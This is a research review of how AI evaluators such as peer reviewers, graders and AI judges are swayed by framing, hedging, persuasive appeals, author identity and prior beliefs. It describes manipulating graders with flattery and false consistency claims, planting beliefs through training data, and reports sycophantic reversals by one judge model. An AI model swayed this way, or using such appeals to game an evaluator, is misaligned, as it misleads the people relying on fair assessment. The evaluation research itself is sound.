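The three versions differ on whether recommendations with reasons are better than no AI. All three find that adding the reasons made people follow the recommendations more often without improving their decisions. They analyse the same experiment, so none tests a newer model. A current model would probably make better recommendations, so deferring to it would do less harm, but it might also write more convincing reasons.

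The experiment also can't show whether GPT-4 favoured persuasive applications, because nobody rewrote the entries to make them more or less persuasive. If GPT-4 did favour them, the reasons it gave could pass that preference on to screeners.

Other experiments have found weaker or less consistent effects. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes one by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues, in which people caught 16.2 per cent of a model's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5 per cent when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. The researchers first presented this as evidence of a "Persuasion Paradox". Their revised paper, in August 2026, reported that the differences among the four conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.055) and dropped the word "persuasion". The SmarterArticles piece concludes that explanations reliably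 raise confidence, but that their effect on accuracy depends on whether the reader can check them.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to see what people looked at while they considered an AI's advice. Explanations drew their attention away from the shift plan, which they needed to judge the advice, but did not significantly change how much of the advice they accepted. Reading an explanation can therefore replace checking without making people more compliant, at least when the task gives them something concrete to check.

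A simple change for prize organisers would be to show screeners the AI's recommendation only after they have formed their own opinion. Several of Solve's screeners suggested this in interviews. Lane and colleagues point out that it could take more time and effort, which would offset some of the benefit of using AI.

### GPT-4 as an advertising juror

The Epica Awards, an advertising competition with a jury of journalists, tested GPT-4-Turbo alongside its official judging. Entrants had summarised their ideas in fewer than 200 words. The model scored the summaries of shortlisted entries from 1 ("Damaging") to 10 ("World Beating"), up to 80 times each, and the organisers averaged the scores after filtering out anomalies.

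These averages correlated at about 0.25 with the jury's scores. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, the model and the jury would rank two entries in the same order about 58 per cent of the time. The model's average score was also higher, at 7.45 compared with the jury's 6.60, and it greatly overrated some entries.

Random variation in the model's scores can't explain much of the disagreement, because averaging so many scores removes most of that variation. A likelier explanation is that the model had only the entrant's own description, which can be excellent even if the advertisement is dull, while the jury could consider more than the text. The trial also covered only shortlisted entries, which probably lowered the correlation because the weakest work had already been eliminated.

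A competition that used this method would favor entrants who write good summaries, but Epica did not report whether the overrated entries had better-written summaries than the others. Campaigns with creative storytelling or a global cause reportedly did well, but the trial, unlike some experiments on other kinds of text, did not separate emotional appeal from the quality of the idea. All these findings are weak evidence because Epica presented them in a mock interview with a chatbot and did not give the number of entries.

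### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The best-known AI dispute at a prize in 2026 was about whether AI had written entries, not whether it had judged them. In May, the literary magazine *Granta* published the five regional winning stories of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers soon accused Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean winner, of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove". *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster*, published in The Argument, reports that the detector Pangram classed his story and the winning story from Canada and Europe as AI-written, and the one from Asia as substantially AI-written. Pangram also flagged a winning story from 2025, but none from earlier years.

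The Commonwealth Foundation (2026), which runs the prize, said that several rounds of readers assess each story before it reaches the judging panel. More than 7,800 writers entered, and at least seven people read each winning story, according to Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026). Nothing in this account suggests that a model screened the entries, so claims that one did are speculation. *Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing, asked the language model Claude about Nazir's story only after the judges had made their choice. Claude's response was that a human had almost certainly not written the story unaided.

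The Foundation spent a month reviewing the winning stories. It discussed the creative process with each regional winner, examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and consulted the judges. In June it cleared all the winners, and Nazir later won the overall prize (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). Another winner, Aruparayil, told The Independent that only humans had worked on the story (*AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*).

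The Foundation's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the detector's results. The Argument cites research that puts Pangram's false-positive rate at 0.5 per cent or less, which would make three unrelated mistakes among five winners very unlikely. But that rate may not hold for this kind of fiction, and the mistakes could be related if the stories share a style that the detector associates with AI. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English. Pangram flagged no stories from before 2025, which is some evidence against a general bias towards flagging the prize's usual style. However, it may have been trained on some of those older stories as examples of human writing. The Foundation also saw drafts and notes that the detector did not have.

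The dispute provides no evidence about how AI evaluators score entries, whichever side is right. Either human judges liked some AI-written stories enough to give them a prize, or the detector made serious mistakes. Short stories also contain very few checkable facts, and their judges are supposed to reward the writing.

A similar case followed in October, when Simbarashe Kundizeza won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing. Pangram classified all of his story as AI-written except for an excerpt from another author's poem, as Mutsaka (2026) reported in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*. Kundizeza denied using AI, and the organisers put the prize under review. He had been cleared by 5 December, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026).

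The Commonwealth Foundation earlier said that it did not screen entries for AI use and had to rely on trust until a good enough detection method existed. The Guardian Nigeria reports in *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize* that the foundation has now delayed the opening of its 2027 prize until January to review its processes and entry rules.

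## Scientific papers rewritten without new results

A research paper contains far more checkable evidence than a short story. If the authors claim that their method beats its rivals, a reviewer can check the table of results. So when rewording a paper changes an AI reviewer's score, a lack of other evidence is a weaker explanation than it would be for an admissions essay.

Papers are also easier to experiment on than grant proposals or job applications. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its submissions, reviewers' scores and decisions, and many authors post their source files online. Researchers can rewrite these files, compile them into normal-looking papers and compare AI scores with human ones.

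### AI reviews at a real conference

Conferences first used language models for small tasks. NeurIPS tested an assistant for its author checklist in 2024, and ICLR gave reviewers AI feedback on their reviews in 2025. AAAI-26 went much further and used AI to review the papers themselves. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, all 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper.

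The organisers then surveyed authors and committee members. On a scale from -2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and slightly more likely to contain errors. The most common complaint in written comments was poor assessment of novelty and significance. Only 14 per cent of the committee members who responded said an AI review had changed their view of a paper. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

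AAAI-26 can't show whether better presentation raises scores, because its AI reviews did not include any. Two experiments on ICLR papers can.

### Six kinds of rewriting

Li and colleagues chose 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, with 20 from each of six bands of human scores. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote every paper along six dimensions, once in each direction. For example, claims of novelty were more assertive in one version and more cautious in another. This produced 2,880 rewrites, and experiments with combined and repeated rewriting brought the total to 4,080. Five AI reviewers scored the originals and the rewrites without being told which were which.

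| What changed | Favourable version | Opposite version | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence: more or less emphasis on reported comparisons | +0.29 | -0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty: assertive or cautious claims | +0.19 | -0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope: broader or narrower framing | +0.14 | -0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions: signposted or woven into the text | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical register: formal or plain | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
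| Vocabulary and syntax: sophisticated or simple | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

(Average change in the overall score, on a ten-point scale, compared with the original paper. Gaps calculated from the averages in Li and colleagues.)

Reframing a paper's claims and evidence changed its scores, but longer words and more complex sentences did not. An author who asks a chatbot to stress how the results compare with earlier work could gain about 0.3 points from these reviewers.

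For novelty and scope, cautious wording lowered scores more than bold wording raised them. This is worrying because a cautious author may be describing the work accurately. The effects were large enough to matter near a pass mark. Li and colleagues treat a score of 6 or more as a weak acceptance, and the share of reviews reaching it differed by 13 percentage points between the two evidence versions, 12 between the novelty versions and 9 between the scope versions. These three dimensions had the clearest effects both on papers that human reviewers had rated highly and on papers they had rated poorly.

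The AI reviewers also scored soundness, presentation and contribution separately. Scores for the novelty and evidence versions differed more on soundness and contribution than on presentation, so the framing affected judgments of scientific merit.

### How much depends on the models

The reviewers behind these averages differed widely. Under the standard instructions, GPT-5 mini raised its scores by 0.33 points for assertive novelty claims and lowered them by 0.38 for cautious ones. GPT-5.5 changed its scores in the same directions, but by only 0.08 each. Claude Sonnet 5 scored both versions below the original paper, by 0.11 for assertive claims and 0.49 for cautious ones.

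The scores also depended on which model did the rewriting. When Li and colleagues asked for all six favourable changes at once, Opus 4.8's versions scored an average of 0.38 points higher than the originals, while GPT-5.5's scored only 0.03 points higher. Opus's gain was also far smaller than the 1.3-point total of its gains from making each change separately. The changes probably overlap, since a paper that stresses its comparisons already sounds more confident about its contribution.

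The researchers also tried stricter instructions, telling the reviewers to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average score of the rewritten papers fell by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, and the papers stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But the gap between the two evidence versions grew from 0.46 to 0.72 points, and the novelty gap from 0.47 to 0.61, so the reviewers did not become less sensitive to framing.

 

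The growth may have occurred because two of the five reviewers, under the standard instructions, gave the original papers averages of 7.7 and 6.9, which left little room for scores to rise. Even so, a conference that tightened its instructions and saw scores fall might wrongly conclude that its AI reviewer had become harder to persuade.

Authors could misread their own results in a similar way. Low scores tended to rise after rewriting, and high scores tended to fall. Under the standard instructions, papers rewritten with stronger evidence framing gained an average of 1.05 points if they had started at 1 to 3, and lost 0.19 if they had started at 8 to 10. Each model usually scored a paper only once, so a very low score was partly bad luck and would probably have risen on a second reading even without rewriting. This does not affect the gaps in the table, because both versions share the same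 original.

### Confident and hedged papers

Macharla Vasu and colleagues studied fewer dimensions in more papers. They took 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 write four versions of each: one confident, one hedged, one with features typical of native English writers, and one with features typical of non-native writers. Six models then reviewed every version separately.

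All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40 per cent of papers and the hedged version higher for 6 per cent, with ties for the rest. The corresponding figures were 20 and 8 per cent for GPT-5.5, and 36 and 27 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Native-like English made no significant difference to any model's overall scores, which is consistent with the null result for vocabulary and syntax in the other experiment. The models could still detect the difference. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to give substantial weight to style, it preferred the native-like version almost seven times as often as the other. Under the normal instructions, four of the six models gave native-like papers higher marks for clarity, which is the score that language should affect. All six gave confidently written papers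 higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence.

### Is confidence rewarded, or hedging punished?

Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers reward confident rhetoric. But their hedged versions of the papers were much further from normal writing than their confident versions. The originals had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, and the hedged versions had 13.6.

| | Original | Non-native-like | Confident | Hedged |
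| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedges per 1,000 words | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 13.6 |
| Boosters per 1,000 words | 1.9 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.6 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.7 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.2 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.0 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.1 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

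(Average overall scores out of 10, from Macharla Vasu and colleagues.)

All six models scored the hedged versions significantly lower than the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, by 0.07 and 0.12 points, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini scored the confident versions significantly lower. On average, the hedged versions scored 0.50 points lower than the originals and the confident versions scored 0.10 points lower.

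The comparison with the originals is flawed, though, because the rewrites had to drop every reference to an appendix, while the originals apparently kept theirs. A reviewer might give some credit for a proof that the authors say is in the appendix, so rewriting could have lowered scores for reasons unrelated to confidence.

The non-native-like versions are a better baseline because the same model wrote them under the same rule about appendices, and they contain about as many hedges and boosters as the originals. For every reviewer, they score within about 0.1 points of the confident versions, while the hedged versions score 0.1 to 0.8 points lower. So the main effect is a penalty for heavy hedging, with little sign of a reward for extra confidence.

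Another experiment with three of the models supports this reading. Adding hedges to the confident papers lowered the scores that all three gave. Removing the added boosters made a significant difference only for Sonnet 4.6, and adding boosters to the hedged papers lowered their scores further. Awkward prose may explain that last result, because simple rules inserted the boosters into sentences already full of hedges.

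The experiment is a weak test of very confident wording. The originals contained so few hedges that the confident versions could remove less than one per thousand words, and these versions added only about one booster. Bolder rewriting might have had a larger effect. Li and colleagues found gains from evidence framing, which also suggests that drawing attention to good results helps more than adding words such as "clearly".

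### Did the rewrites keep the content?

If a rewrite changes what a paper claims, a different score may be justified. Li and colleagues automatically checked that citations, labels, code and supported equations were preserved. For the reported values and findings, they relied on instructions to the rewriting model, which could edit captions, tables and the interpretation of results. Their scope rewrites also come close to changing the substance, since a claim about all languages is broader than one about the three tested.

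Evidence framing may also have made results easier to find. Respondents to the AAAI-26 survey complained that AI reviews misread some tables and equations, so part of the 0.59-point gap may come from results the reviewer would otherwise have missed.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked their rewrites more thoroughly, but two of their measures are not very informative. A measure of similarity in meaning gave the hedged papers 0.998 out of 1 and the confident papers 0.999, so it barely registered the change the experiment was testing. AlignScore, which measures factual consistency, gave them 0.895 and 0.965. Removing the hedges and boosters before scoring raised the hedged papers' score to 0.935, so those words account for much, but not all, of the shortfall.

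Their printed examples show why this is difficult. One original sentence states that papers in different styles "also differ" in content and quality. The confident version changes this to "invariably differ", which is a stronger claim. The hedged version of another sentence describes a method as "seeking to preserve" a paper's content, which leaves open whether it succeeds, and a human reviewer might reasonably ask the authors about that.

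The penalty for hedging is therefore partly a response to the doubt that authors appear to express about their own work. The penalty still looks excessive when the paper contains the evidence, because a reviewer can read the results and decide how much doubt they justify.

### Can AI reviewers recognise better papers?

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* that optimising only the presentation of papers raised their AI scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. Scores for papers that lacked important experiments stopped rising at about 5.0 to 5.5.

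In the study by Li and colleagues, AI reviewers' scores for the original papers also correlated moderately with the average human score, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62 depending on the model and the instructions. These correlations are probably higher than they would be at a conference, because the researchers deliberately included many very good and very bad papers.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human scores more closely (0.88) than human reviewers agreed with each other (0.84). They measure agreement as one minus the average difference between scores, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A model can do well on this measure by keeping its scores near the average, so the result does not show that Sonnet ranks papers better than people do.

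Predicting ICLR's decisions is a harder test. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, Sonnet 4.6 would score the accepted one higher about 71 per cent of the time. The researchers also converted each model's scores into probabilities of acceptance and calculated their average squared error. Guessing 50 per cent for every paper gives an error of 0.250, compared with 0.215 for Sonnet 4.6, 0.238 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.243 for GPT-5.5.

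The 71 per cent figure allows a rough comparison between presentation and substance. If Sonnet's scores for accepted and rejected papers follow normal distributions with equal spread, that figure means Sonnet's own acceptance rates for the two groups could differ by at most about 30 percentage points, whatever pass mark it used. Changing papers from hedged to confident raised Sonnet's acceptance rate by 18 points, since it accepted only the confident version of 21.0 per cent of them and only the hedged version of 2.8 per cent.

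For Sonnet 4.6, the change in wording had more than half as large an effect as the difference between papers that ICLR accepted and papers it rejected. This is a large effect, but it is close to a worst case, because Sonnet 4.6 had the largest swing of the six models and few papers contain as much hedging as the rewritten ones. ICLR's decisions are also an imperfect guide to quality, so substance may have a larger effect than this comparison suggests.

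### Faulty reasoning and planted errors

Planting flaws in papers tests more directly whether evaluators respond to substance. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, damaged the reasoning in 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. Some edits turned a correlation into a causal claim or removed a condition from a finding. Others added a result that the experiments did not support, or weakened a result so that the conclusion no longer followed. Dycke and Gurevych also made harmless edits for comparison, such as switching between British and American spelling.

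They tested 12 combinations of models and instructions, measuring how the damage changed the number of comments about the paper's reasoning, the share of positive comments and the overall score. None of the 12 responded significantly more to the damage than to the harmless edits. The method could detect a response, because a simulated reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered the score stood out clearly on all three measures.

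The result is less conclusive than the title suggests. Three researchers checked a sample of the edits and judged that 90 per cent made the paper less sound, but they often disagreed about individual cases. One bad inference in a long paper may also justify only a small change in the review. Most importantly, the models tested included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old.

Newer systems find many planted errors. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports a test in which the AAAI-26 organisers ran their system on 783 flaws that a model had inserted into published papers. The system detected 64 per cent of them, compared with 43 per cent for the same kind of review written from a single prompt. It caught 76 per cent of the flaws in correctness but only 45 per cent of those concerning significance, which fits the complaints in the survey. The reviews had no scores, so the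 test can't show whether noticing a flaw would have lowered a paper's score.

How well AI reviewers find errors depends heavily on the model. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Given the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI review system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so some systems may have scored well partly by criticising more. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The grant reviews had a similar weakness when a proposal was missing a key team member.

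## Appeals to emotion, authority and prior belief

When a rewrite raises a paper's score, one can often argue that the new version made stronger claims or made the results easier to find. Tasks with a known right answer largely avoid this problem. Praising the examiner doesn't correct a mistake in a solution to an equation, so an evaluator that gives the flattering version a higher mark has made an error. Researchers can also add the appeal without changing the mathematics, and this is easier to check than whether a rewrite of a whole document kept the same content.

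### Persuasive remarks attached to wrong solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors in the arithmetic, the reasoning or the notation, and people checked that they could follow each solution. Fourteen models then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without one of seven kinds of appeal. A solution with one slip may deserve partial credit, but its score should be the same with or without the appeal.

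| Appeal | What it invokes | Cases where scores rose (of 24) | Average change in those cases | Average change in all 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | The evaluator's supposed past judgments | 22 | +3.6% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | The writer's effort | 23 | +2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | The evaluator's role as a logical judge | 20 | +2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert's supposed approval | 18 | +2.5% | +1.5% |
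| Flattery | The evaluator's expertise | 16 | +1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Other people's agreement | 11 | +1.4% | -0.7% |
| Pity | The writer's difficult circumstances | 7 | +0.9% | -1.0% |

(Four models on six benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the scores in Hwang and colleagues.)

The paper's abstract reports average inflation of up to 8 per cent. This is the largest single result in the main table, where a consistency appeal raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average score on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. Hwang and colleagues also exclude every case in which the score fell from the averages they report for each appeal. With those cases included, the most effective appeal raised scores by about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale, and two of the seven appeals lowered them.

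The models overrated the wrong solutions even without an added appeal, and this was a bigger problem than persuasion. GPT-3.5-turbo gave these solutions an average of 4.1 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them 3.0.

Appeals to pity ranked last on every measure. They lowered the scores given by the two strongest models in the table, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B, in 11 of 12 cases. But this is weak evidence that models ignore hardship, because the published example of a pity appeal also concedes that the solution may have limitations. Models gave lower scores to hedged interview answers and papers, so the admission of weakness may have lowered the scores here too.

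Appeals were more effective in combination. Appeals to consistency and identity together raised the scores Qwen 2.5 14B gave by about 8 per cent, roughly twice the sum of their separate effects. Telling the model to ignore attempts at persuasion helped against some appeals but not others. Asking it to explain its reasoning first tended to inflate scores further, because its explanation often included the persuasive language.

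Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not much safer. Llama 3.1 70B raised its scores in more cases than the 8-billion-parameter version did, and GPT-4o did so in more cases than GPT-4o mini. But these counts leave out the cases where scores fell. Averaged over all seven appeals and six benchmarks, GPT-4o's scores fell by 0.7 per cent, while GPT-3.5-turbo's rose by 2.4 per cent. GPT-4o gave noticeably lower marks to solutions that claimed popular support. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and a current model that can easily solve the problem itself may be less influenced by the remarks that accompany a solution.

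Most of these appeals also address the evaluator directly, which few applicants would do. A false statement about how the evaluator judged earlier work is closer to manipulation than to good writing. The study is therefore better evidence about deliberate attacks than about ordinary persuasive prose.

### Legal arguments from stronger and weaker advocates

Legal disputes are closer to real selection, because each side can make a reasonable case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Twenty AI judges (some of them the same model with different reasoning settings) read the facts and one argument from each side, and decided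 who should win.

The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would side with each advocate about half the time. The more successful advocate in each pairing won 58 to 70 per cent of cases on average, depending on the judge. This measure slightly exaggerates the effect because it counts whichever advocate happens to be ahead. With about 100 trials per pairing, chance alone would produce about 54 per cent.

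The effect was much larger when the advocates differed more in ability. In the most unequal pairing, the stronger advocate won 63 to 90 per cent of the time.

| Judge | Stronger advocate won, most lopsided pairing | Decision changed when the order of the parties was reversed | Decision changed after an argument for the other side only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
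| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

(Calculated from Suttle and Lillis. The first three rows use the higher reasoning setting, and the last two Gemini figures are for version 3.1.)

A low figure in the first column can mean that a model holds firmly to its own view or that it can't compare arguments well. Gemini usually kept its view of a case whichever party came first, even after reading only an argument for the other side. GPT-5-nano changed more than half its decisions when the parties swapped places, so it probably couldn't tell which argument was better. An organisation that tested only for resistance to skilled advocates would have picked GPT-5-nano, the worst judge in the table.

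Claude Sonnet 4.5's decisions were stable when it was given only the opposing argument, but it changed them 55 per cent of the time when the conversation also included its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

The researchers tested whether the stronger advocates won by finding better legal points, which would make these results matter less. They gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If content were decisive, the summary should have narrowed the gap between strong and weak advocates. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but not by a statistically significant amount for any judge.

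In a more direct test, an advocate with the summary argued against the same model without it and won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51 to 68 per cent. The researchers calculate that this would happen by chance 0.4 per cent of the time, but their calculation assumes the eight results are independent. The same four judges probably read the same sets of arguments, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the calculation implies.

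Legal content therefore had some influence, but Suttle and Lillis can't say how much of the advantage came from content and how much from rhetoric, because none of their tests kept the legal points fixed while changing only the prose. The four Qwen judges tended to side with the advocate who made more arguments, but Gemini 3 Pro tended to side with the one who made fewer, so making more arguments was not a consistent advantage.

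Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, barely better than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments lowest, but neither graduate did. The AI judges may have been responding to something the graduates considered unimportant, but the graduates' ratings are too noisy to be sure. Each advocate's win rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

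No human judges decided the same cases, so it isn't clear whether these models are easier to persuade than people. A good judge should be open to a better argument, but questions this hard have no agreed answers that would show whether a model was swayed too easily.

### When belief outweighs argument

The experiments so far suggest that persuasive text can raise a model's assessment. But Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found a case in which rhetorically strong arguments received low scores. They built ConvinceQA, a set of 27,756 arguments for and against claims that were subjective, harmful or false, and asked 15 models to score each argument's persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

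A bare assertion that matched what a model had learned in training could score 6 or 7, while a well-made argument for the opposite view scored 1 or 2. This happened even when the model was told to judge only the rhetoric. In one example, the claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 scored 1, and adding "not" raised the score to 6. Neither version offered any evidence, and human raters gave both a 1.

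That example is more extreme than average. For harmful claims, the mean gap between a bare claim and its negation ranged from 0.8 points for a small Qwen model to 2.6 for Aya Expanse 8B, with GPT-4o mini at 1.6. Zahraei and colleagues also read the models' explanations for high-scoring bare assertions. In 88 per cent of the failures, the model gave a high score even though its explanation described the argument as lacking evidence.

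True claims are often more persuasive than false ones, so the models' ratings might reflect accuracy. To rule this out, the researchers invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and trained a model on about 1,000 documents praising him. Afterwards, its rating of the unsupported statement that he was smart rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. The average shifts were smaller, mostly between 1 and 2 points, but they can't reflect greater accuracy because there are no facts about Anvik.

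The same bias affected essays. When two essays had the same structure and quality but different conclusions, the one with the harmful conclusion scored 2.8 points lower with GPT-4o mini, 3.4 points lower with Gemma 2 9B, and only 0.2 points lower with Llama 3.1 8B. In simulated debates where both speeches had the same structure, most of the models tested also favoured the speaker on the true side, which could be useful if people rely on debates between models to find the truth.

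A model may score a persuasive text highly because it already agreed with the conclusion, so a correlation between good writing and high scores does not by itself show that models reward rhetoric. Experiments that compare two versions of one submission mostly avoid this problem because both versions defend the same claim.

It also suggests that the effect of presentation depends on the subject. Applicants for a nursing job will rarely disagree about anything a model has firm beliefs about, so wording can affect the result more. A proposal to overturn an accepted theory might get a low score however well it is written. This is a guess, since ConvinceQA's harmful and false claims are much more extreme than an unconventional research idea.

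Supplying evidence may not solve the problem. When Zahraei and colleagues gave models an authoritative document that supported a claim, the models often relied on their training instead. The researchers' measure of this tendency ranged from 19 per cent for OLMo 3 7B to 90 per cent for Gemma 2 9B. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models grading answers against a supplied reference answer gave unreliable scores when the reference contradicted what they had learned. Relying on training is sensible when a document is false, but it could hurt an applicant whose surprising result is true.

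### Who the evaluator thinks wrote it

An author's reputation can be relevant to a grant application, where the reviewer has to judge whether the team can do the work, but it shouldn't affect how an abstract is scored for spelling or for stating its aim clearly. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, asked four models to score 500 abstracts on ten criteria of this kind. The models scored each abstract with only the first author's name, then again with an invented CV that made the author look either distinguished or undistinguished.

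Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than strong CVs raised them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, showed no significant response to strong CVs but one of the largest responses to weak ones. In a separate test with 1,000 abstracts, adding a famous researcher's name tended to raise scores. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was the least affected overall, perhaps because it contained less information about authors and institutions.

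Many abstracts already had top marks, so for their detailed results Sajeva and Merialdo looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth and decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. This is a flaw because, as with the rewritten papers, extreme scores would tend to move towards the middle after any change to the prompt. A neutral CV would have shown how much of the effect came from this tendency. Their averages for all the abstracts don't have this problem, but the models are old and a tougher scale would have been more informative.

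In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 controversial topics. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten conditions that differed only in the stated source. These included no stated source, a person from China, France or the United States, and a named AI model. This produced 192,000 ratings.

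When no source was given, average agreement was generally above 90 per cent. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered it for all four models, most of all for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, whose agreement fell by about 6 percentage points overall and 24 points on international politics. Agreement on that topic fell by 14 points for Grok 2 and by less than 3 for o3-mini. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85 per cent when the statement came from "a person" and 0 per cent when it came from a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to oppose independence.

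Agreeing with a text is different from judging its quality. The large effects came from topics where the model associated the author's nationality with particular beliefs, so nationality would probably have little effect on how a model rates an application about soil chemistry.

*AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's summary of the study, adds that most of the models agreed slightly less with statements attributed to another AI. This may be compatible with the preference for AI-written résumé summaries, because the models in the résumé study weren't told who wrote each summary and could respond only to the text. A model may favor the style of AI writing and still rate it lower when told that an AI wrote it.

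A model can defer to authority even when it has access to evidence. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges checked and confirmed that a program had moved 200 records to a new database. One judge had also received a false warning from a supposed expert. That judge scored the program 0.70 instead of 0.99 and failed it.

### Hardship stories and emotional appeals

Few published experiments test how AI evaluators respond to emotional appeals in applications. General tests of AI judges do include emotion. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), for example, checks for nine biases, including a preference for positive or negative emotional tone. But a frustrated tone in an answer to a question is very different from an applicant's account of losing a parent.

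The largest relevant experiment simulated criminal trials. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors with different backgrounds and political views in 500 invented cases. The jurors reached a verdict with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Between 68 and 86 per cent of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. Verdicts that changed often became harsher, and 15 of the 20 models were harsher on average after the statement.

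The average changes were small. On a severity scale from 0 to 15, Gemini 3 Flash became 0.55 points more lenient, while Qwen3 and GPT-5.5 became harsher by 0.59 and 0.11 points. Wu doesn't report how often a juror's verdict would change if the model answered again, so some of the changes may be random.

Besides expressing emotion, the statements offered excuses, showed remorse and sometimes admitted facts, and a juror could reasonably treat an admission as evidence of guilt. To separate these effects, Wu used a lawyer's ratings of how moving and how remorseful each statement was. More moving statements led to lighter verdicts for a modest majority of models, but to heavier ones for others, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. A match between the defendant's background and the juror's had a larger and more consistent effect, partly because the models were instructed to play people with particular loyalties.

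Judging requests for financial help is closer to real selection. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models rate applicants, rank them or divide $10,000 among them. The applicants were seeking help with medical bills, rent or education. All 600 requests came from human-written templates, and those for the same situation shared an opening and closing. The middle paragraph either gave no cause for the hardship or attributed it to outside events, the applicant's own choice, or something stigmatised such as heavy drinking, with or without steps towards recovery.

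The models gave more to people whose hardship came from outside events than to people who had caused it themselves. This difference was several times larger than the differences by race or gender, and about ten times larger in some comparisons. Lukk notes that people make similar judgments about who deserves help, and leaves open whether models should do the same.

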